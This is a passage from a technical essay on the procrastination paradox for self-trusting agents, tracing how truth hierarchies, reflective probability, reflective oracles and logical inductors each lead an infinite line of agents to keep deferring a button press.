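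Yablo's list shows why. Let V_n be the sentence "T_{n+1} applies to none of V_{n+1}, V_{n+2}, V_{n+3} and so on". Each V_k contains only the truth predicate T_{k+1}, so the axioms for T_{n+1} cover every V_k after V_n. Over the ordinary numbers, V_n is therefore true exactly if all later V_k are false, which cannot hold for every n. But the theory is consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many truth predicates. For a given proof, we can let the predicate with the largest index apply to the true sentences of arithmetic and then define the others one by one, up to T_0.

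Tarski's separation of levels corresponds to the designer's idea of letting each theory trust only the next. In a later paper, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yablo concludes that separate levels are not enough, because the sequence of languages must also end in a bottom level. The button agents lack this base case. As with chains of sound theories, chains that the language itself cannot describe are an exception. Saul Kripke raised the possibility of descending languages in 1975. He had in mind a chain along one of Harrison's orderings, and that chain has a standard model.

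Leitgeb (2001), in *Theories of truth which have no standard models*, connects these results by deriving the ω-inconsistency of the Friedman-Sheard theory from Visser's theorem and showing that McGee's proof parallels Yablo's paradox. He also proves the ω-inconsistency of a theory that need not rule out true contradictions. This theory keeps McGee's assumptions about "if" and "every", and has both of Friedman and Sheard's rules and an axiom that if "φ is true" is true, then φ is true. A designer who gave up the consistency assumption to escape McGee's theorem would therefore also have to give up this axiom, which is a modest form of trust.

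### Whether truth needs the ordinary numbers

Leitgeb (2007), in *What Theories of Truth Should be Like (but Cannot be)*, gives a reason to reject ω-inconsistent theories of truth, even otherwise attractive ones. A theory of truth is about sentences, which are finite strings of symbols, and it refers to them through their code numbers. An ω-inconsistent theory has no standard model, so its numbers must include nonstandard ones, and some of the "sentences" it refers to are then not finite strings. Such a theory may still be consistent, but one can no longer understand it as a theory of the sentences whose truth it was supposed to explain.

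A theory of truth that keeps the ordinary numbers has to give up something else. Leitgeb lists several things one would want from a theory of truth, and McGee's theorem shows that, in classical logic, a theory with a single truth predicate can't have all of them. The Friedman-Sheard theory rules out the ordinary numbers as a model. Kripke's main theory allows them, but the logic that holds among the sentences it counts as true is weaker than the classical logic of the theory itself. According to Cieśliński, a related axiom system proves both the liar sentence and that the liar sentence is not true. Another version of Kripke's theory keeps classical logic both for the theory itself and for the sentences it counts as true, but "the liar sentence or its negation" is then true although neither part is. Hartry Field keeps the principle that "φ is true" is equivalent to φ for every sentence, but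 he has to change the logic to do so.

Shunsuke Yatabe defends ω-inconsistent theories of truth, which have no standard model, and plays down their odd consequences. *Truth without standard models* (2017) replies with five arguments against such theories. His defence is harder to maintain in second-order arithmetic, where "every set of numbers" really means every set. This rules out nonstandard models, so an ω-inconsistent theory has no model at all.

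Yatabe and others who defend the Friedman-Sheard theory have a stronger case than anyone could make for using the waterfall to guide action. A philosopher can tolerate a few strange theorems about truth if everything the theory proves about numbers and programs is correct. The waterfall, however, proves a false theorem about programs, and the agents act on it when they leave the button to their successors.

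## Agents that trust with probabilities instead of proofs

A proof-based agent either has a proof that a later agent will press the button or has none. In early 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz tried to replace this all-or-nothing trust with degrees of belief. They used a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which shows that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate. The language can still contain a probability function that describes itself almost exactly.

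### A probability function that describes itself

We start with a consistent theory such as PA or ZFC and add a symbol p to its language. P(φ) is the actual probability of φ, and p(φ) is the expression for that probability within the language. P is coherent if we can spread a total weight of 1 over the theory's models so that P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ holds. Every theorem then has probability 1, every contradiction has probability 0, and equivalent sentences have the same probability. We say that P is certain of φ when P(φ) = 1.

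Coherence alone doesn't connect p to P. A coherent P could give φ probability 0.9 and be certain that p(φ) is 0.1. The reflection principle rules this out. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < p(φ) < b) = 1.

The button problem turns on a consequence of this principle:

if P(a ≤ p(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

If P gives any positive probability to the claim that p(φ) lies in the closed interval from a to b, then the actual value, P(φ), does lie there. If P(φ) were below a, P would assign probability 1 to p(φ) being below a, which would leave no probability for the interval. The same argument rules out values above b. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) called this property the strangest thing about the system.

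Yudkowsky's post illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If W is this sentence, then W is equivalent to p(W) < 0.3.

1. If P(W) were below 0.3, P would be certain that p(W) < 0.3. That is W itself, so P(W) would be 1.
2. If P(W) were above 0.3, P would be certain that p(W) > 0.3, which makes W false, so P(W) would be 0.
3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3.

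If the reflection principle used closed intervals, we could set both a and b to 0.3, and P would have to assign probability 1 to p(W) being exactly 0.3. That would make W false, so P(W) would have to be 0 rather than 0.3. The open intervals prevent this. P assigns probability 1 to p(W) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and between any closer bounds one can name, but it assigns a 30% chance to p(W) being very slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance to it not being below 0.3. In the discussion, one defender of the draft was happy to accept this limit, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

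A fixed-point theorem shows that such a P exists. Each coherent function P is matched with the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement that places one of P's values in an open interval. By the theorem, some P belongs to its own set, and this P obeys the reflection principle. No program can compute P, because a program that always gives an answer cannot even assign every theorem of PA a probability above 1/2 and every sentence that PA refutes a probability below 1/2.

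### What the principle seemed to offer

Under Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot accept "if my successor proves φ, then φ". The reflection principle allows an agent a similar kind of trust in its successor, using probabilities. If the agent sees any chance that a successor with the same P will give φ a probability of at least 0.99, then its own probability for φ is already at least 0.99. The agent never has to regard its successor as overconfident, and the successor doesn't need to use a weaker system. Yudkowsky warned, however, that the Löbian obstacle would remain until somebody had a computable version of the theory and had worked through an example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

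Commenters soon found that the principle is a weak guide to action. In one of their examples, G is equivalent to p(G) < 0.1, so P(G) is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 9 on average. Option B pays 5. But there seems to be a P that assigns probability 1 to the agent taking B. P then assigns probability 0 to the agent taking A, and p assigns it at most an infinitesimal probability. The reflection principle doesn't constrain p conditional on such an event. Given that the agent takes A, p can make G more likely than not, so that A looks worth less than 5. The agent therefore takes B, which is consistent with P.

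### The agents still wait

Suppose an agent would slightly prefer to have a later agent press the button. Pressing it itself is worth c, where c is a rational number above 0 and at most 1, a press by a later agent is worth 1, and no press at all is worth 0. Agent i then presses exactly when P(L_i), the probability that a later agent presses, is less than c. In the language of the theory, "agent i presses" means p(L_i) < c.

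Fallenstein showed in 2014 that agents who use this logic fall into the procrastination paradox. Coherence and the reflection principle are enough for a short proof:

1. Suppose that agent j presses. Then P(L_j) < c, so "no agent after j presses" has positive probability.
2. Take any agent k after j. If no agent after j presses, then k doesn't press, which means that p(L_k) ≥ c. So "p(L_k) ≥ c" has positive probability too.
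3. By the reflection principle, P(L_k) really is at least c.
4. But if someone after k presses, then someone after j presses. So L_k implies L_j, and P(L_k) is at most P(L_j), which is below c.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no agent presses. Each agent assigns a probability of at least c to a later press and gets nothing, although it could have gotten c by pressing. If c is 0.99, every agent in the infinite sequence is at least 99% sure that a later agent will press, and none does. The proof applies to every coherent P that obeys the principle, so adding axioms to the base theory doesn't help.

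According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the proof for Christiano's logic doesn't define "someone presses later" by recursion. The proof above doesn't either, since L_i refers to all later agents at once. So the missing base case isn't just a flaw in how L_i is written.

Agents that use PA press the button, and comparing them with probabilistic agents shows what goes wrong here. PA can fail to prove L_j without being committed to any claim about later agents. But if a probability function gives L_j a probability below c, it must give "no agent after j presses" a probability of more than 1 − c. The reflection principle then implies something about the beliefs of j's successors that contradicts this small doubt about them.

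A deadline makes this trust harmless, as it did for proofs. The last agent presses the button, and by the reflection principle P assigns probability 1 to this, so the agent before it can safely wait.

The strict inequality in the agents' rule also matters. Suppose that c is below 1 and that agents also press when P(L_i) is exactly c. The four lines then show only that P(L_k) = c for every k after j, which is possible. Under some functions P, the whole line of agents behaves like the sentence W, with probability c that everybody presses and 1 − c that nobody does. Every agent then presses. But other functions that obey the same reflection principle give every L_i probability 1, and then everybody waits. The designer would need another reason to expect the first kind of function.

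### Where countable additivity fails

Suppose that P(L_i) is above c for every i. By the reflection principle, P assigns probability 1 to p(L_i) > c, and therefore to agent i not pressing. This holds for every agent, so P also assigns probability 1 to none of the first thousand, or the first million, pressing. Yet P assigns a probability above c to some agent pressing.

The usual axioms of probability forbid this. They include countable additivity, by which the probability that at least one of infinitely many listed events happens is the limit of the probabilities for the first n of them. In Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, the version for sentences about numbers is called N-additivity:

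P(some n has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0 has F, or 1 has F, …, or n has F).

For the button, the right-hand side is 0 at every stage, so its limit is 0, while the left-hand side is above c. The same thing happens in a lottery with one ticket for each ordinary number, where every ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is sure to win. Bruno de Finetti and other critics of countable additivity have defended such probabilities, but they are a poor guide for an agent who has to decide whether to wait for the winning ticket.

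Campbell-Moore uses a result of Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir to explain what N-additivity requires. A coherent P is N-additive exactly when its values come from a countably additive weighting of models that contain only the ordinary numbers. The button agents' P has to put weight on models with nonstandard numbers, where the predicted press happens at a nonstandard step, as in the waterfall.

The problem arises even without the button. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noticed that the reflection principle forces nonstandard values through a single sentence G, defined to be equivalent to p(G) = 0.

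1. If P(G) were positive, P would be certain that p(G) is above some positive rational number. G would then be false with certainty, which contradicts P(G) > 0. So P(G) = 0.
2. P is therefore certain that G is false, and so that p(G) is greater than 0.
3. By the reflection principle, P is also certain that p(G) is below 1/10, below 1/100, and below 1/n for every ordinary n.

But every positive real number is greater than 1/n for some n, and the base theory can prove this if it includes the usual theory of real numbers. So P assigns probability 1 to the statement that p(G) > 1/n for some n, but also to p(G) ≤ 1/n for each particular n. No P that obeys the reflection principle over such a base theory can be N-additive, whatever the agents do.

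### Believing in one's own reflection principle

The reflection principle describes P from outside, and researchers call this version outer reflection. A designer can see that P obeys it, but an agent that reasons about its successor's reasoning would want to believe it too. Inner reflection is the corresponding single statement about p that, for all sentences φ and all rational a and b, if a < p(φ) < b, then p gives probability 1 to "a < p(φ) < b".

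Write E for the sentence "p is coherent, gives probability 1 to the theorems of the base theory, and obeys inner reflection". No P that obeys outer reflection can be certain of E. Take a sentence G that is equivalent to p(G) < 1:

1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By outer reflection, P is certain that p(G) < 1. That is G, so P(G) = 1 after all. Hence P(G) = 1.
2. If P is certain of E, it must also accept the argument in line 1 as applied to p. So P is certain that p(G) = 1.
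3. But then P is certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0, which contradicts line 1.

If P does not assign probability 1 to E, it can avoid the contradiction by assigning probability 1 to the statement that p(G) is infinitesimally below 1. When Stuart Armstrong gave a version of this argument in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the reply was that P obeys the reflection principle but assigns probability 0 to the general statement of the principle.

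A small change to the sentence shows why P cannot assign E any positive probability. Let H be equivalent to "p(if E, then H) < 1".

1. Suppose that E is true and that p(if E, then H) < 1. By inner reflection, p gives probability 1 to this inequality, which is H. It therefore gives probability 1 to "if E, then H", a contradiction. So E implies that p(if E, then H) = 1, which means that E implies that H is false.
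2. "If E, then H" can therefore be true only if E is false. So if P(E) is positive, P(if E, then H) is below 1.
3. By outer reflection, P is then certain that p(if E, then H) < 1, and so is certain of H.
4. By line 1, P is then certain that E is false, so P(E) was not positive.

This stronger result rules out a gradual approach, because P cannot condition on a sentence to which it gives probability 0. Researchers had hoped that P might start by giving its own reliability some small probability. An agent could then condition on that reliability, perhaps repeatedly, and gain more self-trust each time.

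A P that is certain of its own coherence can satisfy either outer or inner reflection, but not both. If a designer chooses outer reflection, the agent will be certain that its successor violates outer reflection somewhere, even though the successor uses the same P and doesn't violate it. Similarly, the waterfall's agents are certain that set theory is inconsistent, while their designers rely on its consistency.

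One could try to weaken inner reflection by a margin ε, requiring that if a < p(φ) < b, then p assigns probability above 1 − ε to "a − ε < p(φ) < b + ε". For any particular φ, a, b and ε, P assigns this principle probability 1. If P assigned a violation positive probability, it would also assign positive probability to a ≤ p(φ) ≤ b. By outer reflection, P(φ) would then lie between a and b inclusive, so P would assign probability 1 to "a − ε < p(φ) < b + ε". Applying outer reflection to that statement, P would also assign probability 1 to the claim that p gives the statement probability above 1 − ε. The violation would therefore have probability 0, which contradicts the assumption.

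But the agent needs the principle for all sentences at once, because it can't list in advance everything its successor will think about. Christiano used another variant of the liar sentence to sketch an argument that this is impossible for small ε, though the argument may have ruled out only a slightly stronger principle. Another suggestion was to let ε depend on the sentence, but nobody had a good rule for choosing ε.

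Weakening inner reflection would not block the proof that nobody presses the button, because that proof uses only outer reflection. Adding a margin of ε to the outer principle weakens line 3 of the proof to P(L_k) ≥ c − ε. An agent can then press if its probability for a later press lies between c − ε and c. But nothing guarantees that it will, because every P that obeys the exact principle also obeys the weakened one, including the functions under which everybody waits.

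### Axioms instead of a single function

Christiano and colleagues looked for one function P. Cieśliński and colleagues instead write down axioms for self-referential probability and study what follows from them, as logicians usually do with truth. Their systems contain a symbol Pr for a rational agent's degrees of belief. The axioms include the ordinary laws of probability and the principle that a purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 if and only if it holds. A further rule lets one infer Pr(φ) = 1 once the system has proved φ, even if φ contains Pr.

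One of the two systems requires only finite additivity, and the other adds countable additivity over the natural numbers, which the button agents' P violated, as an axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues report that the second system is consistent and all its purely mathematical theorems are true, but it is ω-inconsistent, because countable additivity gives probability 1 all the properties that McGee's theorem requires of truth. The axiom was meant to keep the probabilities on the ordinary numbers, but the system has no model in which those are the only numbers.

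As in the Friedman-Sheard theory of truth, mathematical soundness protects agents that are ordinary programs, but not agents whose decision to press depends on Pr itself. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb consider the ω-inconsistency almost as bad as a contradiction and reject the system as a basis for further work.

They recommend the finitely additive system, whose theorems are all true of the ordinary numbers under a suitable reading of Pr, but it leaves almost no room for self-trust. No consistent extension of the system can prove that everything provable in that extension has probability 1, even though this is weaker than the claim that everything provable in it is true. The system proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so an agent that could prove the weaker claim could infer that its own system doesn't prove 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own system's consistency, which Gödel's theorem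 rules out.

A still weaker form of trust uses conditional probability: given that the system proves φ, the probability of φ is 1, provided that the condition has positive probability. Cieśliński and colleagues list the consistency of this principle as an open question, but their own axioms appear to rule it out:

1. Let φ be 0 = 1. Its probability is 0 given any condition with positive probability. So by the principle, "the system proves 0 = 1" must have probability 0.
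2. The statement that the system is consistent therefore has probability 1.
3. This statement is purely mathematical, and the axioms say that such a sentence has probability 1 exactly if it holds. So the system proves its own consistency.

The third line would fail for Christiano's P, which can be certain of a mathematical sentence without the base theory proving it.

### Deferring to a later self

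Philosophers had their own principle of trust in a successor. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person defers to their future opinions. If I learn that tomorrow I will give rain a probability of 0.8, I should give it 0.8 now. Critics object that tomorrow's opinions may come from a drug that makes people think they can fly. Van Fraassen regarded the version for a single moment as uncontroversial:

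Pr(φ, given that Pr(φ) = a) = a, if the condition has positive probability.

Cieśliński and colleagues prove that even this version contradicts the finitely additive system. Let λ be equivalent to Pr(λ) < 1. If "Pr(λ) = 1" had positive probability, then by van Fraassen's principle λ would have probability 1 conditional on "Pr(λ) = 1". But "Pr(λ) = 1" implies that λ is false, so "Pr(λ) = 1" must have probability 0. Since "Pr(λ) = 1" is equivalent to the negation of λ, the system has proved that λ has probability 1. By the rule for proved sentences, "Pr(λ) = 1" then has probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that it has probability 0.

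Their result about the original principle is more directly relevant to agents that copy themselves. If an agent's beliefs satisfy the system's axioms and van Fraassen's principle, and its later beliefs will in fact be the same as its present ones, then it cannot be certain that they will be. So an agent that defers to its successor in this sense can't be certain that the successor will have the same beliefs.

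Christiano's P doesn't defer to itself in this way either. It assigns probability 0.3 to W, the sentence that p(W) is below 0.3. But conditional on p(W) being slightly below 0.3, W has probability 1. P's description of itself is accurate only because it never gives the exact value of p(W).

### Keeping introspection by changing its wording

Campbell-Moore starts from a simpler conflict, between the laws of probability and introspection. Introspection requires the agent to be certain that φ has probability at least r whenever it does, and certain that it doesn't whenever it doesn't. Let π be a sentence equivalent to "π does not have probability at least 1/2". If π has probability at least 1/2, the agent is certain that it does, so π gets probability 0, which is a contradiction. If π has probability below 1/2, the agent is certain of that, so π gets probability 1, which is also a contradiction.

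Such sentences can arise naturally. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Hilary Greaves, an insecure boss will promote Alice only if she lacks confidence. Alice can't fake this, so she will get the promotion exactly if she doesn't consider it at least 50% likely. The button agents are in much the same position, because whether a later agent presses depends on how likely it thinks it is that the button will be pressed after its turn.

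Campbell-Moore finds Christiano's approximate introspection interesting but prefers to keep the exact values and reword the principle. The reworded principle, which also appears in the earlier paper *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, uses a truth predicate: if "φ has probability at least r" is *true*, then the agent is certain of it. This requires a theory of truth, such as Kripke's, in which some problematic sentences don't count as true, so the principle imposes no requirement for π.

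In the accompanying semantics, a sentence can have an interval of probabilities instead of a single number. Part of ordinary probability theory then fails. For example, "the liar sentence or its negation" no longer has probability 1. A related construction represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, as some philosophers do for people who lack precise opinions.

Intervals let the button agents stay neutral about L_i, which a single probability does not. Suppose an agent waits only if the lower end of its interval for L_i is at least c. Each L_i depends on later ones without end, so Kripke's method, which settles a sentence only after settling what it depends on, never settles any of them. Every L_i therefore gets the whole interval from 0 to 1, so, as with PA, every agent presses but none has any confidence that its successor would.

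## Reflective oracles and logical inductors

Christiano's function P assigns probabilities to sentences. An oracle he later helped develop does much the same for programs, and it began with a problem in game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. They cannot both predict the other's choice correctly, because whichever was about to lose would switch. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

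Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, let such programs flip coins and consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions a program may be unable to answer by itself. A question consists of a program M and a rational number p, and it asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle O is reflective if, for every M that is sure to halt with output 0 or 1:

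- O(M, p) = 1 whenever M returns 1 with probability above p;
- O(M, p) = 0 whenever M returns 1 with probability below p.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or pick one at random with any odds. It needs this freedom to handle programs like the program M that calls O(M, 0.5) and returns the opposite answer. If the oracle always answered 1, M would always return 0 and the answer would be wrong, and always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.5, M also returns 1 with probability 0.5, which is exactly the threshold where random answers are allowed. A fixed-point theorem again shows that a reflective oracle exists.

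An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u_0 and u_1 be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let E be a program that returns 1 with probability (u_1 − u_0 + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks O(E, 1/2) and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. Since the agent asks only one question, it always halts, even if E simulates other agents that are asking about it. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's random answers make both players choose heads half the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to players who don't know the game they are in. Its strategies are limit-computable,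 meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to them.

### The button with an oracle

The post that carried the button problem over to reflective oracles uses two programs for each agent. A_i returns 1 if agent i presses. B_i is meant to return 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth the probability that B_{i+1} returns 1, so agent i must press if that probability is below 1 and is indifferent if it equals 1:

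A_i = 1 − O(B_{i+1}, 1)

B_i = protect(A_i or B_{i+1}).

(The post's formula has 0 in place of the threshold 1, but its explanation and its proof both need 1.)

Without "protect", B_i would run B_{i+1}, which would run B_{i+2}, and so on forever if nobody pressed the button. Protect(Q) returns 1 with the same probability as Q but doesn't run Q. It queries the oracle on whether that probability is above 1/2, then flips a fair coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer. On tails, it queries 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the last answer, and flips again, halving the interval each time until the coin lands heads. The oracle's answers are the binary digits of the probability, and the procedure needs two queries on average.

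Every B_i returns 1 with probability 1:

1. Suppose that B_i returns 1 with probability below 1.
2. B_i is at least as likely to return 1 as B_{i+1}, so the probability for B_{i+1} is below 1 too.
3. The oracle must then answer 0 to agent i's question, so agent i presses.
4. But then "A_i or B_{i+1}" is certain to be 1, so B_i returns 1 with probability 1, which contradicts line 1.

The agents' questions therefore all fall on the threshold, where the oracle may give either answer. If it always answers 0, every agent presses the button. If it always answers 1, every B_i still returns 1 and is correct about B_{i+1}, even though no agent ever presses the button.

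Both oracles exist. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix the answers to any set of questions in advance and still find an oracle that obeys the rule on all the others. We can therefore fix the answers that the A_i and B_i rely on so that every B_i returns 1 and the agents do whatever we want, and these fixed answers then obey the rule too. For example, we could have agent i press with probability 1/2^(i+2). Each agent would be certain that a later agent will press, yet there would be about a 58% chance that none of them ever presses.

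These agents can end up here, even though any one of them would gain by pressing, because the theorem that they play Nash equilibria covers only finitely many players. The theorem also requires a program that halts and reports the outcome of the game, and B_i halts only because it never checks the whole line.

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a version of the rule for programs that may run forever, but it doesn't help. In that version, the oracle has to answer 0 only if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. A program that searches the line for a press returns 1 if it finds one and otherwise runs forever. It never returns 0, so the rule allows the oracle to answer 1 even if the search never ends.

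With the oracle, the agents can all press, but only because an agent's own press is worth as much as a later one. In that case the oracle seems to do better than Christiano's P, which made every agent wait if the agents pressed only when they strictly preferred to. Suppose instead that an agent's own press is worth c, slightly less than 1, while a later press is still worth 1. Let b_i be the probability that B_i returns 1.

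1. No b_i is below c, by the same argument as before.
2. If agent i has any chance of pressing, waiting cannot be worth more than c, so b_{i+1} = c.
3. The numbers b_i never increase along the line, so all the later ones are c as well.
4. If a later agent k had any chance of pressing, b_k would be greater than b_{k+1}, which contradicts line 3.

So at most one agent in the infinite line can ever press, which rules out the solution in which everyone presses but still allows the one in which nobody does. Fallenstein suggested making later actions matter less and less to the agents' utility, which changes the goal but not the oracle.

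### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives something close to the computable version of Christiano's theory that Yudkowsky had found missing. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to all sentences of a language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises them at each time step.

The algorithm treats each sentence φ as a stock that pays $1 if φ is true. Its price on day n, Pr_n(φ), is the algorithm's probability for φ on that day. A slow theorem prover publishes more theorems of a theory T each day, and traders buy and sell at the current prices. A trader is a program that computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and the strategy must respond continuously to the prices. Continuity matters for sentences about their own prices, such as one that is true exactly if its price today is below 50 cents. If a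 trader bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more, no price would be stable. A trader that responds continuously, buying at low prices and selling at high ones, does neither at some price in between, so the market can settle there.

On each day, a trader's holdings have a value in every "world", meaning every assignment of truth values that propositional logic and the theorems published so far allow. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all worlds and days, are bounded below but not above. For example, if the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the theorem is published. A logical inductor is a computable market that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by simulating more and more traders and finding prices at which the traders' combined strategy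 can gain almost nothing.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would be pricing provability. Valuing shares in all the remaining worlds lets a sentence have a sensible price even if T can neither prove nor refute it. The button agents will need this because no theorem will ever settle the sentences relevant to them.

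Two theorems matter for the button. Both assume that T is consistent, and the second also assumes that T can represent computable functions, as PA can. The first is called provability induction. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be sentences such that a program can write down φ_n in time polynomial in n. Then:

- if T proves every φ_n, Pr_n(φ_n) tends to 1 as n grows;
- if T refutes every φ_n, Pr_n(φ_n) tends to 0.

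The price of φ_n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long for anyone to find by then. If the price were below 1 − ε infinitely often, a trader could make an unlimited profit from a stake of one dollar by repeatedly buying a share below that price, waiting for the proof and collecting the dollar.

The self-trust theorem compares today's price with the price on a later day f(n). The function f must satisfy f(n) > n, and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Let the sentences φ_n be as before, let δ_n be positive rational numbers that a program can compute in polynomial time, and let p_n be rational probabilities, which may depend on the market's prices up to day n in the way a trader's strategy may. Write I_n for a softened version of "Pr_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n". It is 0 if the later price is at most p_n, 1 if the price is at least p_n +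 δ_n, and rises in a straight line in between. If E_n is the market's expected value on day n, and φ_n counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, then

E_n(φ_n · I_n) ≥ p_n · E_n(I_n) − ε_n,

for some errors ε_n that tend to 0. Roughly, if the market learned today that it would later consider φ_n more than 95% likely, it would consider φ_n at least 95% likely now.

The softening handles self-defeating sentences. Let φ_n be "the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is exactly 0.5, φ_n is false, and the market correctly gives it probability 0 conditional on that price. But conditional only on the later price being extremely close to 0.5, the market gives φ_n a probability of about 0.5. Van Fraassen's principle, which requires deference to the exact later value, fails on such sentences.

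### Only finitely many agents press

Garrabrant and colleagues call this self-trust "worthy of a full paper in its own right" and leave out the details. The effect of self-trust on the button agents follows from the two theorems.

Agent n acts on day n and presses exactly when Pr_n(L_n) < c, where c is a rational number between 0 and 1, such as 0.99. L_n is the sentence "for some k > n, Pr_k(L_k) < c". Gödel's method produces such sentences from the market's source code.

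The self-trust theorem gives the agents their usual reason to wait. Let f(n) = n + 1, let φ_n be L_{n+1}, and set the threshold just below c. If agent n+1 presses, L_n is true. If agent n+1 waits, its probability for L_{n+1} is at least c, and by self-trust, agent n's probability for L_{n+1}, conditional on agent n+1 having that probability, is also at least about c. Since L_{n+1} implies L_n, agent n should in both cases assign a later press a probability of at least about c. The suspicious line 3 of the original argument is therefore a theorem here, in probabilistic form.

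The errors ε_n leave open the possibility that the prices stay a little below c and everybody presses. Provability induction rules this out:

1. Suppose that infinitely many agents press.
2. Then for every n, some agent k after n presses. T can prove this by tracing the computation of Pr_k(L_k), so T proves L_n.
3. By provability induction, Pr_n(L_n) tends to 1.
4. So from some day on, Pr_n(L_n) is at least c and nobody presses, which contradicts line 1.

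Only finitely many agents press. After the last press, every L_n is false, and every agent gives it a probability of at least c.

The argument needs T to be consistent and able to trace halting computations, and PA is both. Prices are computable rational numbers, so tracing the computation also shows whether a price is below c. L_n is quick to write down because it is a fixed formula with the numeral for n inserted. Computing Pr_k(L_k) may take an extremely long time, but this doesn't affect the argument.

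The proof also requires c to be below 1. If c = 1, the prices can approach 1 without reaching it, and every agent may press. As with reflective oracles, this possibility disappears if pressing reduces the payoff at all.

A single early press would be enough to get the button pressed, but the logical induction criterion constrains the market only in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee one. If the line of agents starts after the last day on which Pr_n(L_n) is below c, no agent ever presses it. More time to think doesn't help, because an agent may press early on, while the market's prices are still unreliable, but agents that use later prices wait.

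The four lines use no property of markets except provability induction, so any computable way of assigning probabilities will fail like this if it learns easily listed theorems in time. A cruder reasoner avoids the failure by giving "some n has property F" probability 0 until it has found an example. On day n it has no time to compute what later agents will do, so it presses, and so does every other agent. Every L_n is therefore a theorem, yet the reasoner gives each one probability 0 on the day it matters. Like agents that use PA, these agents press because they have no confidence in their successors.

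### What the waiting agents believe

Let T be PA, and take a day m after which nobody presses. PA doesn't prove L_m, since L_m is false and PA is sound. PA doesn't refute L_m either. If it did, it would also refute every later L_n, and provability induction would push those prices to 0. The later agents would then press, which contradicts the choice of m. So PA can never prove that a given press was the last one.

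The prices Pr_n(L_n) converge to a single number q, with c ≤ q < 1. For each n after m, PA proves that nobody presses between day m and day n, so it also proves that L_n is equivalent to L_m. In the limit, a logical inductor gives provably equivalent sentences the same probability, and it gives a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The agents therefore always keep a small doubt that anyone will press later, but it is never large enough to make them press.

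A trader that bet against L_n would be right, but no theorem would ever show it. In the worlds where L_n is true, the trader loses 1 − q on each share it sells at price q. If it sells a share every day, its possible losses are unbounded, so it doesn't exploit the market. A trader that considered only the ordinary numbers could do better, but no formula of arithmetic separates them from the other elements of a nonstandard model, so a trader can't restrict its bets to them.

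The agents are right, however, about any definite period. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. For every n after m, PA proves that nobody presses between day n and day f(n), so the price of this sentence tends to 1. The agents become nearly sure that nobody will press by day f(n), yet they still wait for a press. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something similar about programs that never halt. The market's probability that such a program halts within f(n) steps tends to 0, but its probability that the program ever halts stays above 0 if PA cannot prove that it runs forever. Likewise, the price of "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1, while the price of "PA is consistent" stays below 1.

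Setting a deadline for the press would have stopped the waterfall's agents from waiting, and it works here too. Let R_n be the sentence "some agent k presses, with n < k ≤ f(n)", and let agent n press exactly when Pr_n(R_n) < c. Suppose that only finitely many agents press. Then PA refutes R_n for every n after the last press, because it can trace all the computations involved. By provability induction, the prices Pr_n(R_n) tend to 0, so they eventually fall below c and more agents press, which is a contradiction. Therefore infinitely many agents press, and a line of agents starting on any day eventually gets the button pressed.

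Although a deadline that moves back with every delay would normally be worthless, this one works because PA can settle each sentence R_n, so the market learns from its failures. This holds even if nobody could write out the values of f. However, the designer must replace "at some time" with a computable bound, which changes what the agents are waiting for.

The same question about dates would arise for the related decision theory in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those that keep their promises of high reward. The promise "someone will press eventually" cannot be shown to have failed on any particular day, so the agent could learn which promises to distrust only if they had deadlines.

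### Trusting the limit, and trusting another inductor

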